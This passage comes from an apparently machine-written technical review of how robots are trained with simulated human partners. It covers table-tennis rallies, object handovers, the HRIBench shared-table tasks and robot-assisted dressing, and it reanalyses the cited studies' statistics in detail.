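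Rally length counts every hit by either partner. With the full method, rallies averaged 22 hits and the longest lasted 150. The scoring rules inflate these averages slightly because they count only the longest 50 of up to 60 valid rallies. If the ten left out had lasted two hits each, the average over all 60 would be about 19. The same rule applied to every policy, so it matters less for comparisons.

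Singh and Graesser also describe a 340-hit rally with an amateur that lasted over four minutes. In the study's data, the longest rally across the ten policies each player tested was 345 hits, by the advanced player. No rally with a finished policy from the full method exceeded 150 hits, so the 345-hit rally was probably played with a baseline or an unfinished policy.

Overall, rallies were about 9 per cent longer with the full method than with the baseline. They were about 70 per cent longer for the two beginners and 175 per cent longer for the two intermediate players, but much shorter for the advanced player. Invented numbers show how these figures fit together:

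| Average rally | Each beginner | Each intermediate player | Advanced player | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-round baseline | 7 | 8 | 60 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 12 | 22 | 30 | 19.6 |

The 9 per cent difference was not statistically significant. One person with very long rallies can offset most of the gain for the other four. Without the advanced player, the difference was large and significant, but the researchers had seen that player's results before excluding them.

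The significance tests also use 50 rallies per player and policy, which are not independent. Each player trained each kind of policy only once, so an unusually good or bad training run could be mistaken for an effect of the method. If each player counts as one comparison, four did better with the full method and one did worse. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 37.5 per cent of the time.

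It is also unclear whether skill explains the reversal. The researchers assigned skill levels afterwards, based on the length of each person's rallies across all ten policies. The gap between the advanced player, who averaged 19.4 hits, and the better intermediate player, who averaged 16.8, was not wide. The study establishes only that the method failed for one person out of five.

### New partners

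Two other people from the group also played with each finished policy. Policies from the full method kept about 70 per cent of their rally length with these partners, and the one-round policies kept about 30 per cent. This held even for the policies that the advanced player had trained.

The likely reason is that the later human models covered a wider range of balls. D'Ambrosio and colleagues found something similar with the ball machine. Policies performed well when the range of balls in training was wider than in reality, and badly when it was too narrow or did not include the real balls. The one-round policies had learned in simulation from a person hitting balls to an idle robot, then adapted to that same person, which prepared them poorly for other players.

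These partners were new to the policy but had spent many hours with the same robot and had followed the same instructions about where to aim. Playing with someone who had never seen the robot would be a harder test.

### Giving the robot the better human model from the start

The full method differs from the baseline in that its human model improves and its policy alternates between simulation and reality. To separate the effects of these two changes, Abeyruwan and colleagues trained another policy for each player. This policy started with the human model from the full method's last round of simulation, then had a single round of fine-tuning with 35 per cent of the real training that the other methods received.

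For beginners and intermediate players, this policy did about as well as the full method, so the repeated switching added little by itself. It was mainly useful for producing better data about how people play with the robot. The baseline did worse even with nearly three times as much real practice, so fine-tuning with the actual person did not make up for a wrong human model.

This is among the clearest evidence that the human-model gap can limit a physical robot, because the arm, the simulator's physics and the learning algorithm stayed the same. It also shows that a human model can be good enough with little realism, since the better one was still only 16 numbers.

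The control still depended on two rounds of play with the person, which were needed to build the later model. The researchers also tested, on a small scale, whether a team could guess a suitable model without those rounds. They wrote three sets of ranges by hand and had one person play with the resulting policies, without fine-tuning. A very wide set, with forward speeds of up to 35 metres a second, gave rallies about 40 per cent shorter than the later human model did. A medium set did about as well as the later model.

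So trying to cover everything a person might do is not a good strategy if most of the training balls are ones that nobody hits. But the result for the medium set suggests that careful guesswork can sometimes replace rounds of data collection. The researchers attribute that result to the large overlap between the two models. They do not say how they chose the medium ranges and may have drawn on what they had learned from watching people play.

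### Worse after every return to simulation

Each time a fine-tuned policy went back to simulation for more training, its rallies with the real person became noticeably shorter, even though the human model had just improved. The policy then needed another round of fine-tuning to recover the lost rally length.

Abeyruwan and colleagues attribute this to the remaining differences between simulation and reality. The simulator did not model worn balls or slightly misaligned cameras, and its robot model did not quite match the real robot. The policy adjusted to these differences during fine-tuning, and more training in simulation partly undid the adjustment. Simulating measured delays and adding random variation, two of the usual remedies for the physical gap, had evidently not closed it, and a better simulated person could not close it either.

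Some of the drop may still come from the human model, because it leaves out spin. Spin depends on how a person strokes the ball, but its effects on flight and bounce are physics. Leaving it out therefore contributes to both the gap in human behaviour and the gap in physics, and the study's results cannot be used to separate their contributions.

### Spin and successive shots

D'Ambrosio and colleagues later found that policies did worse on the real robot when the simulator used measured values for the racket's weight and the bounciness of the table and racket than when it used values tuned by trial and error. They suspect that the tuned values compensated for the missing spin. Such compensation works only for balls like the ones used for tuning. Small errors also mattered, since making the simulated ball 2 per cent bouncier cut the real robot's score by a quarter.

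This may help explain the advanced player's results. With that player, the robot's first return tended to be fast with topspin, which makes a ball dip and then shoot forward. The player returned an even faster topspin ball, which the robot hit past the end of the table. The policy had not learned to handle topspin in simulation, and fine-tuning was apparently too short for it to learn.

The exchange also reveals a second omission in the simulator, which picks each ball independently of the robot's last return. With a real player, a fast return tends to bring a faster ball back, and a gentle one tends to make the next shot easier. The policy could not learn this in simulation, so any tendency to hit shots its partner could return easily had to come from the reward for aiming at the middle of the table.

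In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on connected shots improves the play of simulated humanoid robots. They started with a policy trained on independent balls, then trained one version on more independent balls and another in rallies against a slightly older copy of itself. After equal extra training, the version that had played rallies landed the ball more accurately and made more legal returns. Some advantage was expected because both versions were tested in simulated rallies, which resemble the second version's training. The rallies also contained no human behaviour. Still, the result suggests that a human model with connected shots would have been worth trying in the earlier study.

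### Table-tennis robots since 2024

Later robots have reached long rallies without a model of the human player. In *HITTER* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a physics-based program predicts where the ball will go and where the racket should meet it, and a policy trained in simulation moves a humanoid's body to match. The policy practises with randomly chosen racket positions and speeds, so it needs no simulated opponent. The robot's best rally with a person lasted 106 shots, but that figure doesn't show how long a typical rally lasts. The prediction also ignores spin and depends on nine motion-capture cameras and reflective tape on the ball. The result still narrows the earlier finding. A human model matters a great deal when one policy has to learn everything from the balls it meets in training, but less when a separate program can predict each ball as it comes.

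A skilled or very consistent partner can also prolong rallies, making a robot look better than it would with a beginner. In August 2026 the Olympic champion Ding Ning exchanged 20 shots with a humanoid at a public event in Beijing. Luo Ping, who led one of the competing robot teams, told The Beijing News' *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026) that Ding had been feeding the robot balls to prolong the rally, although her shots still varied more from side to side than those in training. In November two robots kept a rally going for 142 shots with no person involved, according to Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026).

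Competitive robots have advanced even further, but an opponent does not share the robot's goal. Ace, a robot from Sony, beat seven of the eight professionals listed in Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) at least once between February and April 2026. Its developers face the same circular problem as Abeyruwan's team. Ace has to play stronger people to learn how they play, and the developers add the shots from those matches to its training. Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, said after losing to Ace that it moves into place early, stops and then hits, so she could not tell where the ball would go. This unpredictability helps in a match, but it makes for a bad partner in a cooperative rally or when carrying a table.

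### Other human models refined in rounds

Few other projects have run the whole cycle with real people and a physical robot. The most similar is the cross-training experiment with screws and a drill, in which the robot updated its model of a person each time the two swapped roles. That model had a weakness similar to that of the one-round policies. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) used recorded human actions to compare cross-training with another method. The two did about equally well when the simulated person repeated the recorded actions, but cross-training did worse than the other method as the simulated person deviated from them.

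Some projects replace the real person in this cycle with a simulated one. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a program that learns a simple human model, uses it to decide how much of a task to automate, and tests the result against a more detailed simulation of human thinking. Whenever the test fails, the program uses that case to refine the simple model. This is an efficient way to choose new data because it concentrates on behaviour that causes failures. But the simple model can become only as realistic as the detailed simulation.

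In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people asked a simulated agent to build towers and then marked where it did well or badly. The researchers trained a model to predict these judgements, used it to improve the agent, and then repeated the process with the improved agent. A household robot would need this kind of model of what people will approve of, as well as one like the table-tennis model, which predicts what they will do next.

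In conversation, too, a trained assistant can change how people behave. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant with simulated users, and some of what it learned carried over to real ones. But people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the simulated users' simple rule for losing patience did not predict. Recording people before the assistant was trained could not have revealed this pattern. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. They propose adding this behavior to the next version of the simulated user, which would start a second round like those in table tennis.

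## Handing over objects and sharing a table with a robot arm

Unlike table tennis partners, who never touch the ball at the same time, two people passing a cup both hold it for a moment, and it falls if either of them misjudges that moment. Abeyruwan and colleagues kept updating their simulated table tennis partner from new rallies, whereas most of the handover policies below trained with hand movements that researchers had recorded or generated in advance.

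### From signal to release

Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020), in *Object Handovers*, describe a handover as a joint action with two phases. The first covers everything before the receiver touches the object, and the second lasts until the giver has let go. Each phase contains smaller steps, and each partner has something to predict at every one:

| Step | The giver predicts | The receiver predicts |
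|---|---|---|
| Signal | Whether the receiver is ready | Which object is coming, and when |
| Reach | Which part of the object the receiver will want to hold | Where the object will stop |
| Contact | When the receiver's hand will arrive | Whether the object will stay still |
| Transfer of load | How quickly the receiver will take the weight | How heavy the object is |
| Release | Whether the receiver's grip will hold on its own | When the giver will let go |

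A good giver also thinks about what the receiver will do next. Someone about to cut paper wants the handles of the scissors, while someone putting them in a drawer can take either end. Small signals help with timing. In experiments that Ortenzi and colleagues review, people reached for an object sooner when the robot used its gaze to communicate. When a robot deliberately let go late, people paid more attention to its head and followed its suggestions more often.

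### Replaying a recorded hand

Chao, Paxton and colleagues (2022), in *HandoverSim*, built a simulated benchmark for handovers from a person to a robot arm. It works as follows:

1. The movements come from recordings of ten people. Each picked up 20 household objects, five times each, and held them out to an imagined partner across a table. This gave 1,000 recordings, each just under three seconds long.
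2. The simulator moves a model of the hand and a model of the object along the recorded paths. The hand doesn't carry the object, because the program moves the two separately and ignores collisions between them.
3. At the end of the recording, the hand stays in its last position and waits.
4. Once both fingers of the gripper have touched the object for a tenth of a second, the program releases it.

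The robot succeeds if it brings the object to a region close to its own base. It fails if it touches the hand, drops the object or takes more than 13 seconds. In this task, a timer replaces the transfer of load, which people manage by feel.

A replayed hand cannot react to the robot, because its motion was recorded beforehand from people who had no robot in front of them. It doesn't pull back if the gripper comes in too fast, or turn the object to help if the gripper arrives from an awkward side. The simulation is therefore harder than a real handover when a person would help, and easier when they would flinch or change their mind. Chao and colleagues call it naive to assume that the person won't react, but they point out that people sometimes pass things without looking because they are busy with something else.

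To check the benchmark, Chao and colleagues compared two methods' results in simulation with their results in an earlier study, in which six people handed objects to a real arm. One method, designed for handovers, keeps choosing new grasps as the hand moves. The other, GA-DDPG, had learned to grasp only stationary objects. The first method succeeded more often in simulation (65 per cent against 50) and with people (82 against 80), and it was faster in both settings. Chao and colleagues describe this as a positive correlation, but two methods would rank the same way half the time by chance, and a lead of two percentage points with six people could easily reverse.

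The simulated success rates were also far too low. Chao and colleagues attribute this to real people adjusting the object to prevent a bad grasp.

### Learning from point clouds

In *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds*, Christen, Hilliges and colleagues (2023) used HandoverSim to train a policy as well as test it. The policy receives a point cloud, a set of points in space that a depth camera measures on the surfaces of the hand and the object.

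Training has two stages. In the first, the simulated hand has already stopped moving. A planner that knows the exact position of everything demonstrates how to take the object, and the policy alternates between these demonstrations and its own attempts. An attempt earns a reward of 1 for a successful handover and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, the hand and the robot move at the same time. The planner cannot deal with a moving hand, so a frozen copy of the first-stage policy replaces it as the teacher.

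A separate network, the grasp predictor, determines when the gripper is in a good position. The arm then moves eight centimetres forward without further correction and closes the gripper.

In 144 test scenes, the policy succeeded 75 per cent of the time when the robot waited for the hand to stop and 69 per cent when both moved at the same time. GA-DDPG's success rates were 50 and 37 per cent, respectively.

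Christen and colleagues then moved both policies to a real arm. Two people held ten objects in prescribed poses, 60 each, and tried every pose once with each policy. Adding up their published results by pose gives these totals:

| How the person held the object | New policy | GA-DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary pose | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Horizontally | 15 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| From above, with the hand covering much of it | 31 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
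| All poses | 82 of 120 | 54 of 120 |

Six other people handed over the same objects in any way they liked. The new policy succeeded in 88.9 per cent of these handovers and GA-DDPG in 80.0 per cent. The new policy was again ahead, as in the simulation, but its lead had shrunk from 23 percentage points to 9. A 9-point lead is about five handovers in 60 and could be due to chance.

Christen and colleagues noticed that people often adjusted the object at the last moment so that the grasp worked, which probably explains part of the change. But the results for free handovers are also very close to those for the ordinary pose, 90 and 78 per cent, so people may have held things in the ordinary way, which suits both policies, when they were free to choose. If so, a benchmark full of awkward poses would exaggerate the better policy's advantage in normal use, although it would still show which policy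 works when someone's hand is in the way.

Success rates did not determine how comfortable people were with the robot. The six people rated how safe they felt while it was moving at an average of 3.2 out of 5 with the new policy and 4.0 with GA-DDPG. They also thought the new policy was more likely to pinch them. GA-DDPG tends to grasp the part of the object closest to the robot, which keeps the gripper away from the person's fingers. There was some sign of this difference in the simulation's contact rates, though not in its success rates. When the robot waited for the hand to stop, the new policy touched the hand in 9.3 per cent of scenes and GA-DDPG in 4.9 per cent.

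Before the real tests, Christen and colleagues had rebuilt the benchmark in a different physics simulator. When the robot waited for the hand to stop, the change of simulator reduced the new policy's success from 75 to 44 per cent and GA-DDPG's from 50 to 19 per cent. Both simulators used the same recorded hand movements, so differences in human behaviour did not cause the drop. It was partly due to the grasp predictor, which started the final movement at the wrong time. Replacing the predictor with a fixed delay raised the new policy's success to 54 per cent.

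### A million generated hands

Recording people is slow, and the recordings cover only 20 objects. *SynH2R* (Christen, Feng and colleagues, 2023) instead generates the hand movements by computer. It chooses a direction for the hand to approach from, then adjusts the fingers until they hold the object firmly but leave the robot somewhere to grip. A separate policy then moves the simulated hand into this grasp and lifts the object to the handover position.

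They trained the same kind of robot policy on recorded and on generated hands:

| Training data | Recorded test hands | Generated test hands, 1,174 new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded hands | 75% | 47% |
| Generated hands | 72% | 56% |

These figures are for a robot that waits for the hand to stop. When the robot and the hand moved at the same time, the policy trained on generated hand movements did slightly better than the one trained on recordings, even when tested on recorded movements (71 against 69 per cent). Users noticed no significant difference between the two policies on a real robot. Generated movement therefore seems to be an adequate substitute for recordings in this task. However, the recordings were made without a robot present, so they are not a very demanding standard.

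*GenH2R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works at a much larger scale, with a million scenes and 3,266 objects. Its simulated hands follow smooth random curves for eight seconds and rotate the object on the way. Wang and colleagues don't claim that every movement looks human, and argue that variety matters more. The hand also has one simple reaction, which is to stop when the gripper comes within ten centimetres of the object. They write that this makes the task more like cooperation than a game of chasing and grasping.

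The policy learned by copying a planner, and its success depended heavily on which planner it copied. One planner was given the hand's final position from the start and went straight there. A policy that copied it succeeded in under 1 per cent of the recorded test scenes, because nothing in the camera's view explained the planner's movements. The best planner looked ahead only as far as the object's path was predictable and then planned again, and a policy that copied it succeeded in 87 per cent. Like an oracle skill, a simulated teacher can therefore have too much information.

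Six people compared the new policy with the 2023 point-cloud policy and GA-DDPG on a different make of robot arm. They used five objects, first with simple movements and then with long, quick ones. They later tried 15 new objects without knowing which policy was running, and were sometimes deliberately uncooperative.

| Test | GenH2R | Point-cloud policy | GA-DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, robot waits for the hand | 87% | 75% | 50% |
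| Simulation, both move | 86% | 69% | 37% |
| People, simple movements | 27 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| People, long and quick movements | 21 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| People, 15 new objects | 65 of 90 | 26 of 90 | 39 of 90 |

The new policy came first everywhere, by a wide margin. The two older policies swapped places, but the difference between them was small in each test. Even on the 15 new objects, Fisher's exact test gives about a 6 per cent probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. But the point-cloud policy had certainly lost the large lead it held in simulation.

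Wang and colleagues suspect the grasp predictor, the same component that had failed in the second physics simulator. They also found that the published code makes the point-cloud policy wait 1.5 seconds before moving, even in the test where both partners are supposed to move from the start. The recorded movements last three seconds, so half the motion is over by then. When Wang and colleagues repeated the work without the wait, success in that test fell from 69 to 26 per cent, below GA-DDPG's 37, so one line of code had determined which method ranked higher in simulation. The original developers added the wait because people move faster than the robot and an early start causes collisions, but readers could not have learned of it from the success rates.

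The two real studies also produced opposite rankings of the two policies. The point-cloud policy beat GA-DDPG in its developers' laboratory but lost to it in the other, which used a different arm, different cameras and mostly different objects. One simulated ranking cannot match both results, so before blaming a simulation for a wrong ranking, it helps to know whether a second real laboratory would reproduce the first one's ranking.

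*Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025) extended the approach by training a policy on camera images from simulated 3D scenes and then testing it on a real arm with a range of people and objects. Other benchmarks from 2025 cover wheeled robots and robot hands with several fingers.

In *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025), 16 participants moved a cardboard box after the robot had started towards it. In some conditions they then waited for the robot to take it, and in others they let the robot approach first and brought the box to it. Their movements were still partly scripted because they were following instructions, but unlike a replayed hand, they timed their movements according to the robot's.

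### When the robot is the giver

A robot that gives an object is harder to simulate, because success depends on what the person's hand does. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the simulated hand still. The simulator checks whether the arm can reach the handover position, whether the object arrives near the palm, whether it fits in the gripper, whether the robot avoids the hand, and whether the gripper leaves free the part the person needs to hold. The last check applies only to objects, such as screwdrivers, that people have to hold in a particular way.

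Zhang and colleagues tested four methods in simulation and then with 30 people, each of whom received the same five objects with every method. That makes 150 real handovers per method, the same number as in the GenH2R tests but with five times as many people.

| Method | Simulated success | Success with people | Touched the hand in simulation | People's safety rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
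| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 73.3% | 6.3% | 3.7 |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 56.7% | 3.6% | 2.4 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 63.3% | 6.6% | 2.9 |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 2.8 |

Intent-Handover, which generates a likely hand position from a written description of the handover, came first both in simulation and with people. Contact-Handover fell from second in simulation to last with people. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.4, and a random ordering of four methods would put the best one first a quarter of the time. The lower three methods scored so closely with people that their order could be due to chance. Still, anyone relying on the simulation would have thought Contact-Handover almost as good as Intent-Handover, when it was 17 points worse with people.

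The mix of objects doesn't explain this. In the real test, people received three objects with a particular way of holding them for every two without, while the simulated average weights both kinds equally. Reweighting the simulated scores to match the real test doesn't change the order.

Zhang and colleagues think noisy cameras hurt Contact-Handover's performance. The method predicts which parts of an object people will touch, and small errors made the gripper cover the part the person wanted. The other three methods did better with people than in simulation, partly because people turned their wrists to suit the robot.

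Contact-Handover touched the simulated hand least often, yet people rated it the least safe because its gripper got in their way and objects sometimes slipped. The simulated check measures whether the robot hits a hand that never moves, while people were judging whether they could take the object without putting their fingers somewhere uncomfortable.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that failures to leave the right part free are a better guide to people's opinions than the overall success rate. The method with the fewest such failures did get the best ratings, but the pattern doesn't hold across the other methods. FC-Handover had the most failures of this kind, 9.2 per cent, but came second for comfort and naturalness, while Contact-Handover had the second fewest and came last for comfort. The comparison is also less reliable because the simulator records only the first check that a handover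 fails, so a method that often fails an earlier check has fewer chances to fail this one.

Letting people use the object is a more direct test. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026), 12 people took a mug, a ladle, a screwdriver, a hammer and a paintbrush from a legged robot and had to use each one immediately. The study compared two methods of choosing how to present the object, with 60 handovers for each method. Both methods used the same software to grasp and move, so any difference in the results should come from the presentation.

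### Three kinds of person at the table

A handover has one agreed purpose. At a shared table, a person may also point at things, work on the same object as the robot, or reach across and take something away. *HRIBench*, published in July 2026, tests robot arms in all these situations. (An unrelated benchmark from 2025 has the same name.)

*HRIBench* tests three policies. Two of them, GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from large numbers of pictures and texts, then train it on recordings of robots at work. The third policy, ACT, learns by imitation without starting from such a network.

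The benchmark describes each situation in a scenario script, a list of acts with five entries each:

aₜ = (rₜ, gₜ, cₜ, mₜ, ρₜ)

Here r is the person's role, g the goal, c the constraints on timing and order, m the range of movements the person might make, and ρ the conditions for reward and success. In a script for passing a cup, for example, one act might specify that the person is a collaborator, the cup should end up in her hand, the robot must not let go before her hand is steady, and she may reach from the left or right at various speeds.

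A language model writes the scripts, and another model turns descriptions of human movement into a moving skeleton. The researchers discard scenes with errors, such as a hand passing through an object or a person never reaching the place she is pointing at. Only 786 of 2,000 generated interactions passed these checks, so about 60% were unusable even before anyone judged whether the human behaviour was realistic.

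The 13 tasks fall into three groups according to the person's role:

| Person's role | What the robot has to do | Best success rate | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | Work out what she wants from a gesture or demonstration | 0.533 | Misunderstands the gesture, or starts before she has finished it |
| Collaborator | Time its movements to hers, as in a handover | 0.500 | Does the right thing too early or too late |
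| Intruder | Stay safe and recover when she interferes | 0.100 | Continues with its old plan, comes too close, or fails to put things right |

Each task had 50 interactions for training and ten for testing. The published rates are consistent with three instructor, seven collaborator and three intruder tasks, which would make the best results 16 of 30, 35 of 70 and 3 of 30. If so, the 95 per cent interval for the intruder tasks runs from 2 to 27 per cent. All three policies succeeded in 10 per cent of the intruder trials, so the low result doesn't depend on one weak model. The evidence that vision-language-action models are better than ACT is weaker, since they led by only 16 successes to 13 in the instructor tasks.

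*HRIBench* also measures timing and safety. The timing measures include idle time, the delay before the robot responds, how well its movements coincide with the person's, and whether it does things in the right order. The safety measures cover collisions, contact with the person, and how the robot responds to contradictory instructions and disruptions.

In the collaborator and intruder tasks, every policy had a perfect score for order, but at best half of the collaborator tasks and a tenth of the intruder tasks succeeded. The robots failed because they had not learned when to hold back, or what to do once a person had made the next step pointless. They would fail for the same reason in the living-room example, when the person puts the cup back because she wants a refill.

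### Simulated interaction as extra training data

The physical test in *HRIBench* used GR00T N1.5 on a small, different arm, with one task for each role. As described earlier, training on 20 real demonstrations per task gave 3 successes in 30 trials, and training on simulated interactions first gave 13. The results for each task were:

| Task | Real demonstrations only | Simulated interactions first | Chance of a gap this large if both were equally good |
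|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver an object in response to gestures | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 35% |
| Take an object out of a box together | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 30% |
| Place an object while a person interferes | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9% |
| All three | 3 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 0.7% |

The last column comes from Fisher's exact test. In the task with interference, one policy had all four successes and the other had none. If the two were equally good, one of them would have all four in 420 of the 4,845 possible arrangements, or 8.7 per cent, so even this split is weak evidence of a difference on a single task.

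The total is much stronger evidence that the added simulation helped across these three tasks. It doesn't show that the benefit is the same for every task, or that it would reappear if the researchers trained both versions again. The calculation also treats the 30 trials as independent.

The test doesn't show why the simulated data helped. The policy trained on it had more practice with the arm and the objects, and also with people. Training a third policy on the same amount of simulated data without a person in it could have separated the two effects. The improvement in the task with interference suggests that the simulated people mattered, but four successes are too few to confirm it.

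The researchers used simulation here for training, and a simulated scene can be useful for that without being accurate. They ran only one of their three models on the physical arm, so the test cannot show whether the benchmark ranks models as real people would. The handover benchmarks did attempt that comparison. Even if a simulator's rankings did not match people's, it could still be worth using to train robots when real demonstrations are scarce.

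The researchers warn against treating the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation. The generated people don't have the variety or ambiguity of real ones. The simulator also detects contact from labels on the hand and its distance from objects, without modelling the physical contact in detail. GR00T N1.5 has a perfect combined safety score of 1.000 in the collaborator tasks, but that score doesn't measure how hard the arm would press if it touched someone.

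## Dressing a person and carrying a load: tasks with physical contact

Benchmarks that only record whether a robot has touched someone are of little use when the task requires contact. A robot that draws a sleeve up a person's arm pulls on the arm through the cloth for a minute or more, and two partners carrying a table feel each other's movements through it. In both tasks, each partner's response to the other's force changes the force they both feel.

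### Cloth, skin and force in a simulator

The table tennis simulator could calculate a ball's flight from its position, its velocity and a single figure for air resistance. A sleeve can't be described as simply because it can fold, stretch and catch in many ways. NVIDIA FleX, the simulator used in two of the dressing studies below, models cloth as particles connected by springs. Researchers have to choose the stiffness of the springs and the friction between the cloth and the arm, and the right values differ between garments.

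Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *One Policy to Dress Them All*, found that their simulated clothes stretched more than real ones. When the robot pulled a sleeve too high above the arm, it still went on in simulation but caught in reality. They also penalised the simulated robot for exerting more than 1,000 units of force, because the cloth began to pass through the arm at about that point. They warn that these units are not equivalent to newtons, so the policy was trained with a force limit that has no known physical value.

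Dressing is harder to simulate when the person's arm moves. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their policy on still arms because FleX became unstable when cloth rubbed against a moving one. They also left force readings out of the simulated training, since no current simulator makes them realistic for clothes. Yet force readings are most useful when the camera can't see the arm well. Robohub's *robots dress humans without the full picture* explains that a long sleeve hides the elbow, whose position affects how hard the robot has to pull.

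Even a perfect simulation of cloth would leave out the person's response. If a cuff catches on her elbow, she may lift the elbow to free it, or pull her arm back and tighten the snag. As with handovers, a recording made without the robot cannot include this response.

### A simulated person who learns to be dressed

Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, gave the simulated person a policy of her own and trained it together with the robot's. The two policies were separate neural networks, but they shared one reward. In simplified form it was

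r = w₁ × progress − w₂ × stretching of the garment − w₃ × force on the person − w₄ × awkward posture

where the weights w set how much each part counts. The person could therefore learn to move her hand towards the opening while the robot brought the sleeve to her. An earlier paper, *Learning Human Behaviors for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2017), had proposed this kind of human model, which represents what a cooperative person is able to do and not what people typically do.

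Clegg and colleagues also simulated three impairments: involuntary arm movements, a stiff elbow, and muscles with 10 to 60 per cent of normal strength. The person's policy received the severity of the impairment as an input, but the robot's policy did not and had to infer the person's abilities from its observations.

With a fully able partner, the robot put one sleeve of a hospital gown on her in all 100 test attempts. The same policies also succeeded every time when the person made involuntary movements, but in only 53 per cent of attempts when she was weak and 57 per cent when her elbow was stiff. Training with weakness raised the success rate for weak partners to 99 per cent, and training with stiff elbows raised the rate for stiff elbows to between 95 and 99 per cent, depending on the elbow's range of motion.

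At first the robot was quick but rough. It took about a second and a half to put on a sleeve, and the peak force on an able partner stayed below 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms, in just 9 per cent of attempts. When training began with a heavy penalty on force, the robot learned to hold the gown just out of reach and never dressed anyone. Clegg and colleagues therefore trained for success first and raised the penalty afterwards. The share of attempts below 50 newtons then rose to 95 per cent with an able partner, but only to 65 per cent with a weak one. Even 50 newtons is a lot of force, and Hao and colleagues later stopped any trial with a real person at 18 newtons.

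For safety, a Meka humanoid robot took the place of the person in the physical test, and a PR2, a two-armed research robot, dressed its arm. Clegg and colleagues first steered the PR2 through a dressing attempt by hand and measured the forces. They adjusted the stiffness, damping and friction of the cloth in Assistive Gym, an open-source simulator of care tasks, to match those forces, then trained a new policy there. The trained PR2 succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts with the Meka's arm straight and in all 20 with the elbow bent at 45 degrees. The force at the PR2's gripper never exceeded 8.35 newtons.

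This is good evidence that the robot's movements carried over to real cloth, at least for one gown and two arm positions. It doesn't show whether collaboration carries over, because the partner in the version of the simulation that led to this test only tried to hold an arm still. Nobody has checked whether real people would move as the jointly trained partner did. They may not, because two policies trained together can learn behavior that works only with each other, as the self-play agents in Overcooked did.

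### Eight people in virtual reality

A simulated person who holds still needs a realistic body, even if her behaviour doesn't have to be realistic. Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) found this in *Assistive VR Gym*, which connected Assistive Gym to a virtual-reality headset so that a real person could take the place of the simulated one. The avatar bent at the waist when the person leaned.

They had already trained policies for four tasks on two robots, the PR2 and the Jaco, a single arm that they mounted on the wheelchair:

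- In feeding, the robot had to get at least 75 per cent of the food on a spoon into the person's mouth.
- In drinking, it had to do the same with the water in a cup.
- In scratching, it had to make at least 25 scratching movements near an itch on her right arm.
- In bathing, it had to wipe at least 30 per cent of the markers off her right arm while she lay in bed.

Each policy was trained through 50,000 attempts, each lasting 20 seconds, on a simulated man or woman of average build who held the same pose throughout the attempt. When members of the laboratory put on the headset, the robots often failed to approach them. In one bathing trial the PR2 moved away from the person, and in one scratching trial the Jaco went behind the wheelchair.

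Erickson and colleagues traced the failures mainly to two features of the simulated bodies. All the men were the same height, as were all the women, and nobody bent at the waist. They retrained the policies, varying torso height over a 20-centimetre range and starting each waist joint up to 10 degrees either way from upright. They kept the rest of the training the same.

Eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 24 then tried every combination of task, robot and policy once, in a balanced random order.

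| Task and robot | Original policy, simulated people | Original policy, real people | Revised policy, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, PR2 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Feeding, Jaco | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking, PR2 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| Drinking, Jaco | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching, PR2 | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Scratching, Jaco | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing, PR2 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Bathing, Jaco | 28% | 0% | 0% |
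| Average | 46% | 33% | 46% |

In the automated test with simulated people, the revised policies scored about the same as the originals, so the improvement appeared only in tests with real people.

Most of the gain, though, comes from the Jaco's drinking and scratching tasks, and its feeding got worse. Neither the original nor the revised policies ever succeeded at bathing, although the revised ones earned more reward there. People rated the original bathing policies an average of 1.2 out of 7 for success. Over all four tasks, they rated the revised policies significantly higher for success, comfort and safety.

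Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Eight trials that each succeed or fail can only give multiples of 12.5 per cent, so the 42 and 45 per cent figures must come from some other calculation. People also practised each task with a revised policy before the trials began, which may have given that policy a slight advantage.

This was one round of the kind of correction the table tennis researchers repeated. The headset suited this correction because a person's height and the way she leans are visible in virtual reality. But someone who sees a washcloth reach her arm in a headset feels no pressure, so she has no reason to flinch or push back.

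### Sleeves on real arms

Wang and colleagues trained a robot arm to dress people in simulation, then tested it on real people without any training on the physical robot. The robot starts with the garment's shoulder opening in its gripper and has to pull the sleeve over the person's right hand, round the elbow and up to the shoulder, using a single depth camera. Training one policy on all positions of the person's arm worked badly, so they divided the positions into 27 ranges and trained a policy for each. They then trained a final policy, partly by having it imitate those 27.

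Once the sleeve has passed the elbow, the main part of the reward is

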